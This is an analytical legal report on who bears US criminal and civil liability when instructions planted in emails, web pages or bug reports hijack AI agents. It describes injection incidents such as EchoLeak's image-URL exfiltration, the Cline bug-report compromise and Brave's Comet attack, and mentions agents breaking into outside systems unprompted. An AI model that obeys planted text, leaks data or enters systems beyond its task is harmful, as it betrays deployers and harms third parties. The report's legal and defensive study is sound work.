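# Legal responsibility when planted instructions make an AI agent break into a computer

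## How text read by an AI agent becomes a break-in, and who is involved

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can send messages, run commands or log in to computer systems. Companies use agents to sort mail, search the web and write software, and most of that work involves reading text that strangers wrote. If a stranger hides instructions in that text, the agent may carry them out. It could then send confidential files outside the company or run an unknown program on its servers, without anyone guessing a password or sending a virus.

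The law on who is responsible for these break-ins is unsettled. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA, 18 U.S.C. § 1030), deals mostly with people who enter a computer without permission. With planted instructions, one person writes the text and someone else's software acts on it, often using genuine permissions. The attacker is the person who writes and places the instructions. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use and gives it tools and credentials. The user is the individual who sets the task, often an employee or customer of the deployer. The vendor is the company that supplies the agent or its underlying model. The victim is whoever loses data or control of a machine, and is quite often the deployer.

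### How an agent works

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to summarise the week's mail about a project. The program around the model, called the host, assembles one long text from the deployer's standing instructions, the employee's request and a description of each available tool. The model writes a continuation of that text. If the continuation is a properly formatted request to search the mailbox, the host runs the search and adds the messages it finds to the text, which the model then continues. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. The model only writes requests, and the host executes them with credentials (passwords or access tokens) that the deployer supplied.

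Ordinary software usually ties a request to one logged-in person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that with agents, the actor that picks an action, the person who asked for the task, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may be four different entities. Some agents also keep a memory from one task to the next, or start further agents for parts of a job without asking anyone, as TechInformed noted in its report on guidance that the US cyber agency CISA and its British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts issued on 1 May 2026. Because of that memory, text that an agent reads during one task can influence what it does in a later one.

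The weakness lies in that single long text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older problem called SQL injection. A visitor to a website types database commands into a form meant for, say, a name, and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never treat the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far, whether they come from its user's order or a stranger's email.

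David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs against a job description. A candidate adds a hidden line telling the model to approve the application, and the model may follow it. Developers can train a model to prioritize its user's instructions, label outside text as such, or screen for attempted attacks. These measures make an attack harder, but they impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks, so he thinks the problem may never be fully solved.

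### Planted instructions and the confused deputy

Security researchers call the technique prompt injection. In the direct form, as described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, someone types malicious content straight into the AI system. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves it in an email, document or web page for an agent to read. Planted instructions are always indirect. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "agent hijacking" when they lead an agent to take harmful actions. Unlike a person who attacks a company's chatbot directly, someone who plants instructions may never use the company's system himself and may touch only his own web page.

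The text does not have to be visible to people. White letters on a white background work because software extracts them like any other text. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* lists examples that security researchers have documented: comments hidden in web page code that direct an agent to leak credentials, payment links with directions for a $5,000 transaction, and commands to delete backups.

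On 6 August 2026, Judge Walter Spader of the Connecticut Superior Court sanctioned a litigant, Matthew Elliott, whose motions contained white-on-white text instructing any AI that reviewed them to agree with his arguments. The judge found the text because he was reading the docket on paper and noticed odd gaps. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes the ruling as apparently the first US decision to sanction a prompt-injection attack on a court. Judge Spader relied on the good-faith rules for court filings and the court's inherent authority, and he revoked Elliott's right to file electronically. The ruling gives little guidance on cases where an agent has sent files away or run a program.

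Computer scientists have an older name for what goes wrong in those situations, the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. In the textbook example, a compiler (a program that translates source code) has permission to write to a billing file. A customer without that permission names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. In the same way, an attacker without access to a company's mailbox gets an agent that has access to read it for him. Surapani and colleagues describe this as outside content borrowing the authority of the human the agent serves.

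The harm that planted instructions can do depends on the agent's tools. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct control of those tools. The programmer Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three ingredients of data theft: access to private data, exposure to an outsider's text, and a way to send information out. An agent that can run commands or log in to other systems is dangerous even without private data of its own.

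### Case A: confidential files leave a mailbox

An outsider emails a company employee. The company's AI assistant, which can search the employee's mail and files, reads the email while answering an ordinary, unrelated question from the employee, and instructions in the email make the assistant send confidential files to the outsider. The outsider is the attacker, the company is the deployer, the employee is the user, and the assistant's supplier is the vendor. The employee may notice nothing. The victims are the company and any customers or staff whose information was in the files.

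The closest documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs it from the disclosures of Aim Labs, the security researchers who found it. The attacker sent an employee an email that read like normal business correspondence and so passed the filter Microsoft had built to catch such attacks. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email together with internal material. Copilot's answer included a reference to an outside image, with confidential details in the image's web address. The program that displayed the answer fetched the image automatically, without the employee clicking on anything, and that request carried the details to the attacker's server through one of Microsoft's own services.

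Aim Labs built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which deployed a fix on its servers in May. Both published on 11 June 2025. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database listed it as 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak under controlled conditions, and Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers. As far as anyone has established, no company lost data through it, so there was no one to charge or sue for theft. Later descriptions sometimes make it sound like a real theft. Bush and Gray, for instance, write that an email "reportedly caused silent exfiltration" from connected company services. EchoLeak is good evidence that Case A can happen with a widely sold product, but it doesn't show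 how a court would treat such a case.

Data can leave by different routes in different products. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a related demonstration in which researchers sent a crafted email to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The outgoing request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. This makes it harder than in EchoLeak to prove later which computer did what.

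### Case B: an outsider's program runs on a build server

A software company lets a coding agent read the bug reports that the public files against its product. A developer asks the agent to sort the latest ones. Text in one report makes the agent install an attacker's program on the company's build server, the machine that assembles software for release. The person who wrote the report is the attacker, the software company is the deployer, the developer is the user, and the supplier of the coding agent is the vendor. The company is also a victim, and its customers may be too if the attacker's program ends up in the software they download.

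Something very similar happened to Cline, which makes an open-source coding tool of the same name. According to the company's *Post-mortem* (2026), on 21 December 2025 it set up an automatic process on GitHub, where it develops its code, in which Anthropic's Claude model analysed each new bug report. Claude could run commands on the machine that handled the reports, and any GitHub user could start the process by filing a report. The process had few permissions and no publishing credentials. The nightly job that built and published new versions did have those credentials, and the two shared temporary storage. An outsider who got code running in the bug-report process could tamper with the stored files and so reach the nightly job.

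The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, according to his account in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). He tried again several times over the next five weeks, got no substantive answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the process within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token (a kind of password for software) and left the exposed one working. The next day an anonymous correspondent contacted Khan and said he had valid Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

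At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry from which developers download software. The only substantive change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, on the machine of anyone who installed the update. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a report of roughly 4,000 downloads before then. Cline says that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that nobody took user data. But several thousand people may have ended up with software they had not asked for, which by LWN's account had full access to their systems.

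Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, but he says it is unclear whether that person got in through the text of a bug report, which he calls only the most obvious path. News accounts tend to treat that route as established. A prosecutor would have to prove it, or else base the case on the later use of the stolen token, which is a much more conventional crime.

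The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* lists the culprit as unknown. It names Anthropic among the system's developers, Cline as the deployer, and both Cline and the users of its program among those harmed. Neither the database nor Cline reports an arrest, a criminal charge or a lawsuit. The incident also differs from Case B in having no real user. Each run began when a member of the public filed a report, so the attacker could both supply the instructions and start the agent by filing one.

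Planted instructions can also make an agent leak data. Levi's *GitLost* describes a demonstration by the firm Noma Security in which a report filed in an organisation's public code repository led GitHub's agent to disclose material from the organisation's private repositories. The attacker did not need a login at the organisation.

### Case C: an agent enters another company's system

A firm uses an agent with a web browser to collect information about suppliers, and an analyst there asks it for a price comparison. One of the pages the agent opens contains instructions planted by an attacker. They make the agent log in to another company's system, with a password included in the text, and copy customer records. Neither the firm nor the analyst has an account on that system or has ever asked for one.

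The attacker is whoever wrote the page. The deployer is the firm, the user is the analyst, and the vendor is the company that sold the agent. The victim is the third company, which has no relationship with any of them and whose logs may show only a visit from the firm's agent. The deployer is therefore the first party the victim will want to hold responsible, whereas in Cases A and B the deployer is among those who suffer the damage.

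Case C is hypothetical, the only one of the three cases without a documented incident in this report. Its last step is realistic enough, since *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that agents broke into outside organisations during 2026 without an attacker directing them.

### The provisions of the federal statute

Congress enacted § 1030 in 1984 and last amended it in 2020, according to Counsel Stack's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. In *Cybercrime and the Law*, the Congressional Research Service counts seven categories of conduct that the statute prohibits. The categories relevant to planted instructions cover obtaining information, fraud, and damage. A separate subsection lets victims sue.

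*Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, in the official text on GovInfo, defines several terms. A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means nearly every machine on the internet. A person "exceeds authorized access" by entering a computer with permission and then obtaining or altering information in it that he is not entitled to obtain or alter. "Damage" means impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. "Loss" means a victim's reasonable costs, such as the cost of investigating and restoring a system, plus lost revenue and other costs caused by an interruption of service.

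| Provision | Conduct | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining certain financial records, federal government information, or information from any protected computer | Intent as to the access |
| § 1030(a)(4) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and by that means furthering a fraud and obtaining something of value (use of the computer alone counts only above $5,000 in a year) | Knowledge, and intent to defraud |
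| § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command, and as a result causing damage without authorization to a protected computer | Knowledge as to the transmission; intent as to the damage |
| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization and as a result causing damage | Intent as to the access; recklessness as to the damage |
| § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization and as a result causing damage and loss | Intent as to the access; none stated for the damage and loss |
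| § 1030(g) | Civil action against the violator by anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation; needs one of five listed factors, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year; two-year time limit; no action for negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware | That of the underlying violation |

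## Who accesses the computer when an agent does the acting

Every offence in the table above except § 1030(a)(5)(A) applies to someone who "accesses" a computer. The statute defines "exceeds authorized access" but not "access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court took access to mean entering a computer system or a part of one. It is usually obvious who entered when the hacker is human, but there are several candidates when an agent does the acting.

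The attacker wanted the break-in and wrote the instructions that led to it, but his computer may never have exchanged a message with the victim's. The deployer and the user supplied the login and often the machine that sent the requests, though neither wanted the break-in. The model that generated every click may have run on the vendor's servers. Who accessed the computer matters because the intrusion offences also require intent. If the law treats the deployer as the one who accessed it, possibly nobody has committed the offence, because the deployer did not intend the break-in and the attacker, who did, would not count as having accessed the computer.

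Courts have rarely had to decide who accessed a computer. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, observes that parties to CFAA cases have nearly always disputed authorization instead. The first federal appeals court to consider an AI agent under the statute was dealing with a shopping assistant that did what its users asked, but its reasoning is still the best available starting point for cases involving planted instructions.

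### The shopping assistant in Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity is an AI start-up whose browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and works much like Google Chrome. Comet has an optional agent, which the court called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find an item on Amazon, the browser loads an Amazon page, and the Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant applies them to the page, and the browser requests the next page from Amazon. The court, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, noted that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs both the user's direction and the servers' instructions.

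This kind of agent can use the cookies and passwords in the user's browser. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that the agent is then practically the same as the user to a website, even though the vendor need not receive the passwords.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products had no permission to enter the store. Browsers normally send websites an identifying line of text called the user-agent string. Comet sent the same one as Chrome, so Amazon could not use it to pick out the Assistant. Educated Guesswork points out that browsers have long imitated each other's strings, since some websites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. Amazon found another way to detect and block Comet, and Perplexity released an update to get round the block, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.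 In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* of 31 October 2025, Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into its store. It sued four days later under § 1030(a)(2) and California's counterpart to the CFAA.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a rival social network and entered Facebook with logins that Facebook's users had voluntarily shared, and it continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. The Ninth Circuit held that this was unauthorized because Power "needed authorization both from individual Facebook users" and from Facebook, which owned the servers. Judge Chesney likewise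 reasoned that a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's, though she thought the question close. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and, according to the legal services company HaystackID, required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order within about a week (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026).

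### Why the Ninth Circuit chose the user

On 4 August 2026 a unanimous panel of the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the two steps of the panel's reasoning in *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). First, the panel found that the user's browser, not Perplexity itself, communicated with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers exchanged messages only with the Assistant on the user's computer.

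The panel then considered whether Perplexity entered Amazon's computers by using the Assistant as its tool. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person. The Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not be the one accessing the computers. The panel concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but these activities "by themselves" did not amount to entry.

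Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers played an active part because they directed what the Assistant did in password-protected areas. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. He said much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

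Earlier cases had not settled who accesses the computer. The panel said that the *Power Ventures* court had "assumed without discussion" that Power accessed Facebook, and had focused on authorization. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court declined to find access by a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to users. The Assistant plainly did more than passively collect data. But, as the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes, the developer's servers again did not communicate directly with the website's, and the panel treated this as decisive.

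The panel also relied on lenity, the rule that courts read a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies in civil suits under the CFAA too, because the same words define both the crime and the civil violation. Amazon's reading "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for helping Perplexity gain access. The panel doubted that Congress wanted this for people who use an assistant to shop.

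If the Assistant is a tool rather than a person, someone else must have accessed the computer, but that doesn't establish whose tool it was. The panel chose the user because the requests came from the user's machine and the user had asked for the shopping. When planted instructions make an agent break into a computer, the requests still come from the user's machine, but the user didn't ask for the break-in.

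The panel limited its decision, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the civil law of wrongs, such as negligence) for what the Assistant does, and whether a vendor might, on different facts, control an agent so closely that the vendor itself accesses the computer. It also preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service, in a footnote. In comments added to McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that vendors now face an "undefined and currently invisible line", beyond which a court will treat them as the actor.

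On 18 August, Amazon asked a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). It argued that the panel had not deferred to Judge Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to a summary by MLex (2026). On 10 September, the court denied the petition and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

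On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint relies more on contract law than hacking law and alleges that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. The August decision only predicts who will probably win, based on an early record of how Comet works, so evidence that Comet works differently could still change the answer.

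### Wu's objection and the errand test

Wu doubts that the location of the software is a lasting way to identify the accessor. Agents are moving off the user's machine. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer. The website then receives requests directly from the vendor's side, so the vendor might become the accessor under the panel's approach, even though the user asked for the same thing and got the same result. Wilson Sonsini already advises vendors to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other people's websites. Following this advice improves a vendor's legal position but doesn't necessarily make its product safer.

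Wu proposes that courts ask whose purposes the agent was serving. On this view, an agent carrying out its user's task is the user's instrument wherever it runs, and courts would presume that the vendor shares the user's permission to enter. The website's owner could rebut that presumption by showing that a particular access served the vendor's own ends, for instance if the vendor used a customer's login to get in for its own commercial project. Wu draws this from agency law, the rules about people who act for others, under which an agent's authority covers the principal's objectives and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving them. In *Joel v. Morison* (1834), an English court held that a master is liable for what a servant does on the master's errand but not for a private "frolic".

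The errand idea has some support, though contested, in California wiretapping law, where judges make a similar distinction. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal court treated a software vendor as an extension of the company whose communications it recorded, not as an eavesdropper, because the vendor did not use the recordings for its own benefit. Courts have since split over the test, and in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025) the court considered instead what the vendor was capable of doing with the data.

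In practice, as Wu acknowledges, the website's owner never sees the instruction that defines the agent's task. Wu replies that the owner can study the requests in the site's logs and obtain the rest through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial. That works fairly well against a known vendor, but less well when nobody knows who wrote the instructions.

### Both tests applied to planted instructions

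Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated an attack on Comet that begins when a user asks it to summarise a page on the discussion site Reddit. According to Educated Guesswork, instructions planted on the page let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and extract email from the user's Gmail. Amazon cited the danger of criminals hijacking Comet in its complaint, but the panel found Amazon's evidence of security harm limited and didn't consider who would be accessing the computer after a hijacking.

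Which machine sent the requests seems a poor test of who accessed a computer, and the panel's opinion leaves room for a better one. In an attack like Brave's, the Gmail requests would come from the user's browser, in his own session. Under that test, the user would have accessed his own mailbox, as he was entitled to, and there would be no break-in even though someone had stolen his email.

The panel called the user the accessor because the Assistant helped him carry out "specific acts on Amazon.com" that he wanted done. In the Reddit attack, only the attacker wanted anyone to open the mailbox, so if the Assistant has to be somebody's tool, it seems to be the attacker's at that moment. The panel's worry about turning ordinary users into criminals supports this reading, as does its view that Congress aimed the CFAA at hackers.

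The attacker's lawyer could reasonably reply that Perplexity's servers sent detailed instructions throughout a shopping trip, and the panel held that sending instructions was not, by itself, access. Someone who leaves one paragraph on a web page has done much less, and lenity protects unsympathetic defendants too. The best answer is probably that Perplexity's instructions carried out someone else's request, and the panel could identify that person as the accessor, whereas there is no such person behind a planted instruction. A court would still have to extend the Amazon decision to accept that argument.

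Wu's test leads more directly to the attacker, because the agent is carrying out his task. It also gives the same answer whether the agent runs on the user's laptop or the vendor's servers. But Wu designed the test to distinguish vendors from users, so it too would have to be extended to cover an attacker. Agency law assumes that someone gave the agent a task and the authority to perform it. It can explain why the theft falls outside the user's task, but it less clearly makes a stranger who never had any authority over the agent its principal. A court would have to treat the attacker like the vendor in Wu's exception, as someone who uses another person's session for his own purposes.

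An agent may also follow instructions from both its user and an attacker during the same task. For example, it may open a file to answer its user's question and then, because of planted text, send part of the file to an attacker. To determine which text led to which action, a court might need all the records of the agent's work, which may be hard to collect. HaystackID notes that these records can be split between the user's device, the user's account and the vendor's systems.

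### Access from a distance

The attacker could also argue, more simply, that he never accessed anything because his computer never connected to the victim's. *United States v. Morris* (1991), one of the earliest appeals under the CFAA, makes this hard to accept. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a self-spreading program, from a computer at MIT. It spread partly through flaws in widely used mail software and partly by guessing passwords, and it reached many computers on which Morris had no account. The federal appeals court in New York upheld his conviction for intentionally accessing computers without authorization, even though he had not logged in to those computers himself or selected them one by one.

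*Morris* is an imperfect precedent because the judges focused on whether the access was unauthorized and whether Morris had to intend the damage. They assumed that the worm's entries were his, much as the *Power Ventures* court did with Power's. The worm was also Morris's own program, whereas planted instructions work through software that someone else chose and put to use. Even so, it would be odd to count writing a password-guessing program as access but not writing a paragraph that makes an agent use a password.

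There is a broader precedent for attacks that arrive by email. In *America Online v. National Health Care Discount* (2000), a federal court in Iowa reasoned that a person who sends an email uses every computer that relays it, and so accesses them all. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's later description of access as entry. It would also add little here, because anyone may normally send mail to a company's address, and the wrong is what happens after the email arrives. It would not help when the instructions are on a web page, which the agent fetches itself.

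*Ryanair v. Booking Holdings*, a case in the federal district court in Delaware, offers another basis for liability. Ryanair complained that outside suppliers were entering the password-protected part of its website to obtain tickets that Booking.com then sold. Booking.com had not entered the site itself. Judge William Bryson accepted that a company could be liable under the CFAA for directing, encouraging or inducing someone else's unauthorized access, and in July 2024 a jury found that Booking.com had induced such access with intent to defraud. Bryson set the verdict aside in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved the $5,000 in losses its claim required, but he did not reject inducement as a basis for liability.

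So at least one court has accepted liability for a defendant that did not itself connect to the computer. The comparison with planted instructions is also awkward because Booking.com's suppliers were businesses that knew what they were doing. On the Ninth Circuit's view an agent is not a person, so the attacker has not induced anyone by instructing it, and the person or company that deployed it does not know what is happening. Prosecutors can avoid this problem with 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), which covers people who wilfully cause a criminal act. A company suing for its losses cannot so easily rely on a rule of criminal liability, and would probably do better to argue that the attacker accessed the computer himself, using the agent as a tool.

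### California's wider wording

California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA, Penal Code § 502) makes it easier to hold the attacker liable. It applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses or "causes to be accessed" any computer, system or network. Its definition of access is also wider. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) quotes the part about causing input to a computer or data processing with it, and the full definition also includes instructing a computer. Under § 502(j), a person who causes access to a computer in one jurisdiction from another counts as having personally accessed it in both. An attacker in another state or country would find it difficult to argue that he only put text on a web page.

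Yet this wording did not help Amazon. The panel acknowledged that California's "access" is broader, but it held that Amazon's two claims "rise and fall together" because a court must still identify the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. It decided that this person was the user. The panel did not discuss whether Perplexity's servers also helped to cause the access by sending navigation instructions, though it might have been expected to. An attacker could cite the decision to argue for a narrow reading of "causes".

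The attacker would have a weaker case than Perplexity. The shopper had asked for the access that the servers helped bring about, whereas with planted instructions the attacker makes the request. A deployer also contributes by switching the agent on, but the Act requires knowledge, and a deployer unaware of the planted text does not knowingly cause the entry. The Act also lets victims sue, so this wording matters in civil claims as well as prosecutions.

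### Access in the three cases

In Case A, the assistant searches the company's own mail and file system on behalf of an employee who is allowed to use it, and it runs on machines operated by the company or its vendor. No outsider has entered the system if access is judged by where the software runs. If access is judged by whose errand the assistant is carrying out, the attacker enters when his instructions make it open files that the employee's question did not call for.

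EchoLeak is less straightforward, because Copilot retrieved the internal material while answering the employee's question. If Copilot had already opened all the leaked material for the employee, the attacker redirected information without causing a separate entry. A prosecutor would then have to argue that the attacker's use of the assistant was an entry into the mailbox. California's wording is more helpful to the prosecutor, because causing a computer to process data or produce output counts as access there.

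Case B is the easiest of the three. The agent installs a program that the attacker wrote, and the program then runs on the build server. This is close to *Morris*. If the program also lets the attacker send commands to the server, he has entered it in the ordinary sense, and no theory about agents is needed.

It would be even easier to attribute the access at Cline to the intruder if he did come in through a bug report, because by filing it he would also have set the agent's task. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning points to a person in that position as the one who accesses the computer. Whoever later used a stolen token to publish on npm entered npm's registry directly.

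The two tests diverge most in Case C. Under the architectural approach, the analyst or the firm is the accessor if the requests to the third company came from a browser on the analyst's computer. The statute's "whoever" can mean a company or an individual, and the Ninth Circuit did not have to choose between an employee and an employer because its user was a consumer with his own account. If the same agent ran on the vendor's servers, the vendor might be the accessor instead, even though the planted text, the password and the stolen records would be the same. The panel left that question open.

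Under the errand test, the attacker accessed the computer in both versions, because the analyst and the firm asked only for a price comparison. A court that took the Ninth Circuit's concern with hacking seriously would probably reach the same result. In California, it could rely on the statutory words "causes to be accessed".

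## Whether the access is unauthorized when the agent's credentials are valid

Even if a court accepts that the attacker accessed the computer by means of the agent, a prosecutor using § 1030(a)(2) must still prove that the attacker had no authorization or exceeded it. The attacker can answer that the agent logged in with genuine credentials, that nobody guessed a password or bypassed a login screen, and that the agent opened only files it had permission to open.

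### The gap argument

Khanna argues that the statute has a gap here. He starts from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States*, the 2021 decision on the meaning of "exceeds authorized access", and reasons in four steps:

1. Someone is liable only if he passes a closed gate, by entering a computer, or an area within one, that is off limits to him.
2. The agent passes only open gates, because it holds valid credentials and stays within its permitted scope.
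3. The attacker passes no gate. He puts instructions in his own content, which the agent has permission to read.
4. The attack therefore succeeds without anyone exceeding his authorized access.

Khanna therefore wants Congress to amend the definition. In the meantime, a defence lawyer could follow the same four steps when asking a court to dismiss a charge.

### What Van Buren decided

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, could search a state law enforcement database, but his department allowed searches only for police work. According to Dorsey's *The Supreme Court Update* (2021), he ran a licence plate for an acquaintance in exchange for money, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld his conviction under the CFAA. The Supreme Court reversed it by six votes to three.

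The case depended on the word "so" in the definition of exceeding authorized access, which covers information that a person with permission to enter is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The government thought "so" included the circumstances, and Van Buren was not entitled to look up a plate for a bribe. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, thought it referred only to the method, which is using a computer one has permission to use. On her reading, a person breaks this law by taking information from a folder that is closed to him, but not by taking information he may access for a forbidden purpose. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". It feared that the government's reading would make criminals of employees who read the news on a work computer.

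Van Buren was an insider using his own login, and both sides agreed that he had entered the database himself and had permission to do so. The Court described the statute's other phrase, "without authorization", as protection against outside hackers. The first step of Khanna's argument states the law fairly, but the Court had no reason to consider an outsider who, like the attacker here, works through an insider's access.

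The Court also left open, in a footnote, whether a gate must be technological or can be a contract or policy. The digital rights group EFF found the footnote odd because most of the opinion seems to point towards technological limits. Ohm, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, takes the less common view that the law should give a cease-and-desist letter the same force as a password.

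AI agents make this open question harder. A deployer may tell its assistant in plain English never to open the payroll folder, yet leave the folder technically readable. The model will usually comply, but no software enforces the rule, so it falls somewhere between a technical barrier and a written staff policy. A deployer that wants a court to treat the folder as off limits would do better to remove the agent's permission to read it. The question matters less for the attacker, because he never had permission to open any folder, either under a policy or through a password.

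### Whose permission counts

The same folder can be open to an employee and closed to a stranger, so a court can only say whether a gate is up or down for a particular person. Khanna's second step is about the agent's permission and his third is about the attacker's conduct. Neither deals with the fact that the attacker himself has no permission to read the company's files.

The attacker cannot borrow the agent's permission, because the agent has none of its own, at least if a court follows *Amazon v. Perplexity* and treats it as a tool. Its credentials record the deployer's decision to admit certain people, and the attacker is not one of them. If the employee accessed the files, the access was authorized and there was no break-in, but if the attacker accessed them, he did so without authorization. The gap argument is therefore about who accessed the computer, and the validity of the credentials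 adds little to it.

Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, argues that using a valid password should not by itself make access authorized. He compares computers with buildings, whose owners show by familiar signals who may come in and by which route. He likens the open web to a public square that anyone may visit. Once an owner requires authentication, such as a password, he considers access unauthorized unless it comes from the account holder or the account holder's agent (in the older legal sense of a person who acts for another).

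Kerr takes the rule from cases about keys. In *Douglas v. Humble Oil* (1968), an employee had a key to his employer's house so that he could feed the pets. An Oregon court held that he trespassed when he used it to enter for another reason. Kerr reasons in the same way about *United States v. Rich*, where Rich paid an employee of one of LendingTree's customers for the customer's login, then used LendingTree's financial information without paying the company. The password was genuine and its holder had handed it over, but Rich was using it for his own purposes, so Kerr thinks he had no more right to use it than a thief would. By contrast, Kerr's assistant acted with full authority when she collected students' assignments from his email account at his request.

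In June 2026, while the Amazon appeal was pending, *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) restated the test for AI agents, under which a person who borrows a login is authorized only while acting for its owner.

This sounds rather like the purpose limit that the Supreme Court rejected in *Van Buren*. Five years before that case, Kerr argued that an owner who grants an account lets the holder use it for any reason, but someone who borrows the account has narrower rights. Otherwise the holder could let anyone in, and the owner would lose control over who has access. Van Buren was an account holder, not a borrower. According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, Barrett cited Kerr's work five times. That is encouraging for his general approach, but the case did not involve a shared password and she did not rule on the agency test.

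The attacker who plants instructions never holds a password, so he is not quite like Rich or the pet feeder. He is closer to the stranger in another of Kerr's examples, who intercepts a cookie and uses it to open the victim's email. A cookie is a long number that a website gives the browser after a login to keep the user logged in. The stranger's session is valid, but Kerr concludes that his access is unauthorized because the cookie is in effect a temporary password. An attacker who steers an agent through an employee's logged-in session also uses a login that someone else completed. A court would have to extend Kerr's reasoning from people who use a session directly to people who write text for software that does so. The arguments about that step are the ones about access in the previous section.

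### Permission obtained by a trick

The attacker might instead argue that the agent gave him the files willingly. *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (9th Cir. 2004) suggests a reply. In a commercial lawsuit, one side's lawyer sent the other side's internet provider a subpoena for practically all of that side's email, far more than the rules allowed. The provider assumed the subpoena was valid and released some messages, many of them private or unrelated to the case. The court held that the provider's consent was no defence if the lawyer and her client had knowingly exploited its mistake.

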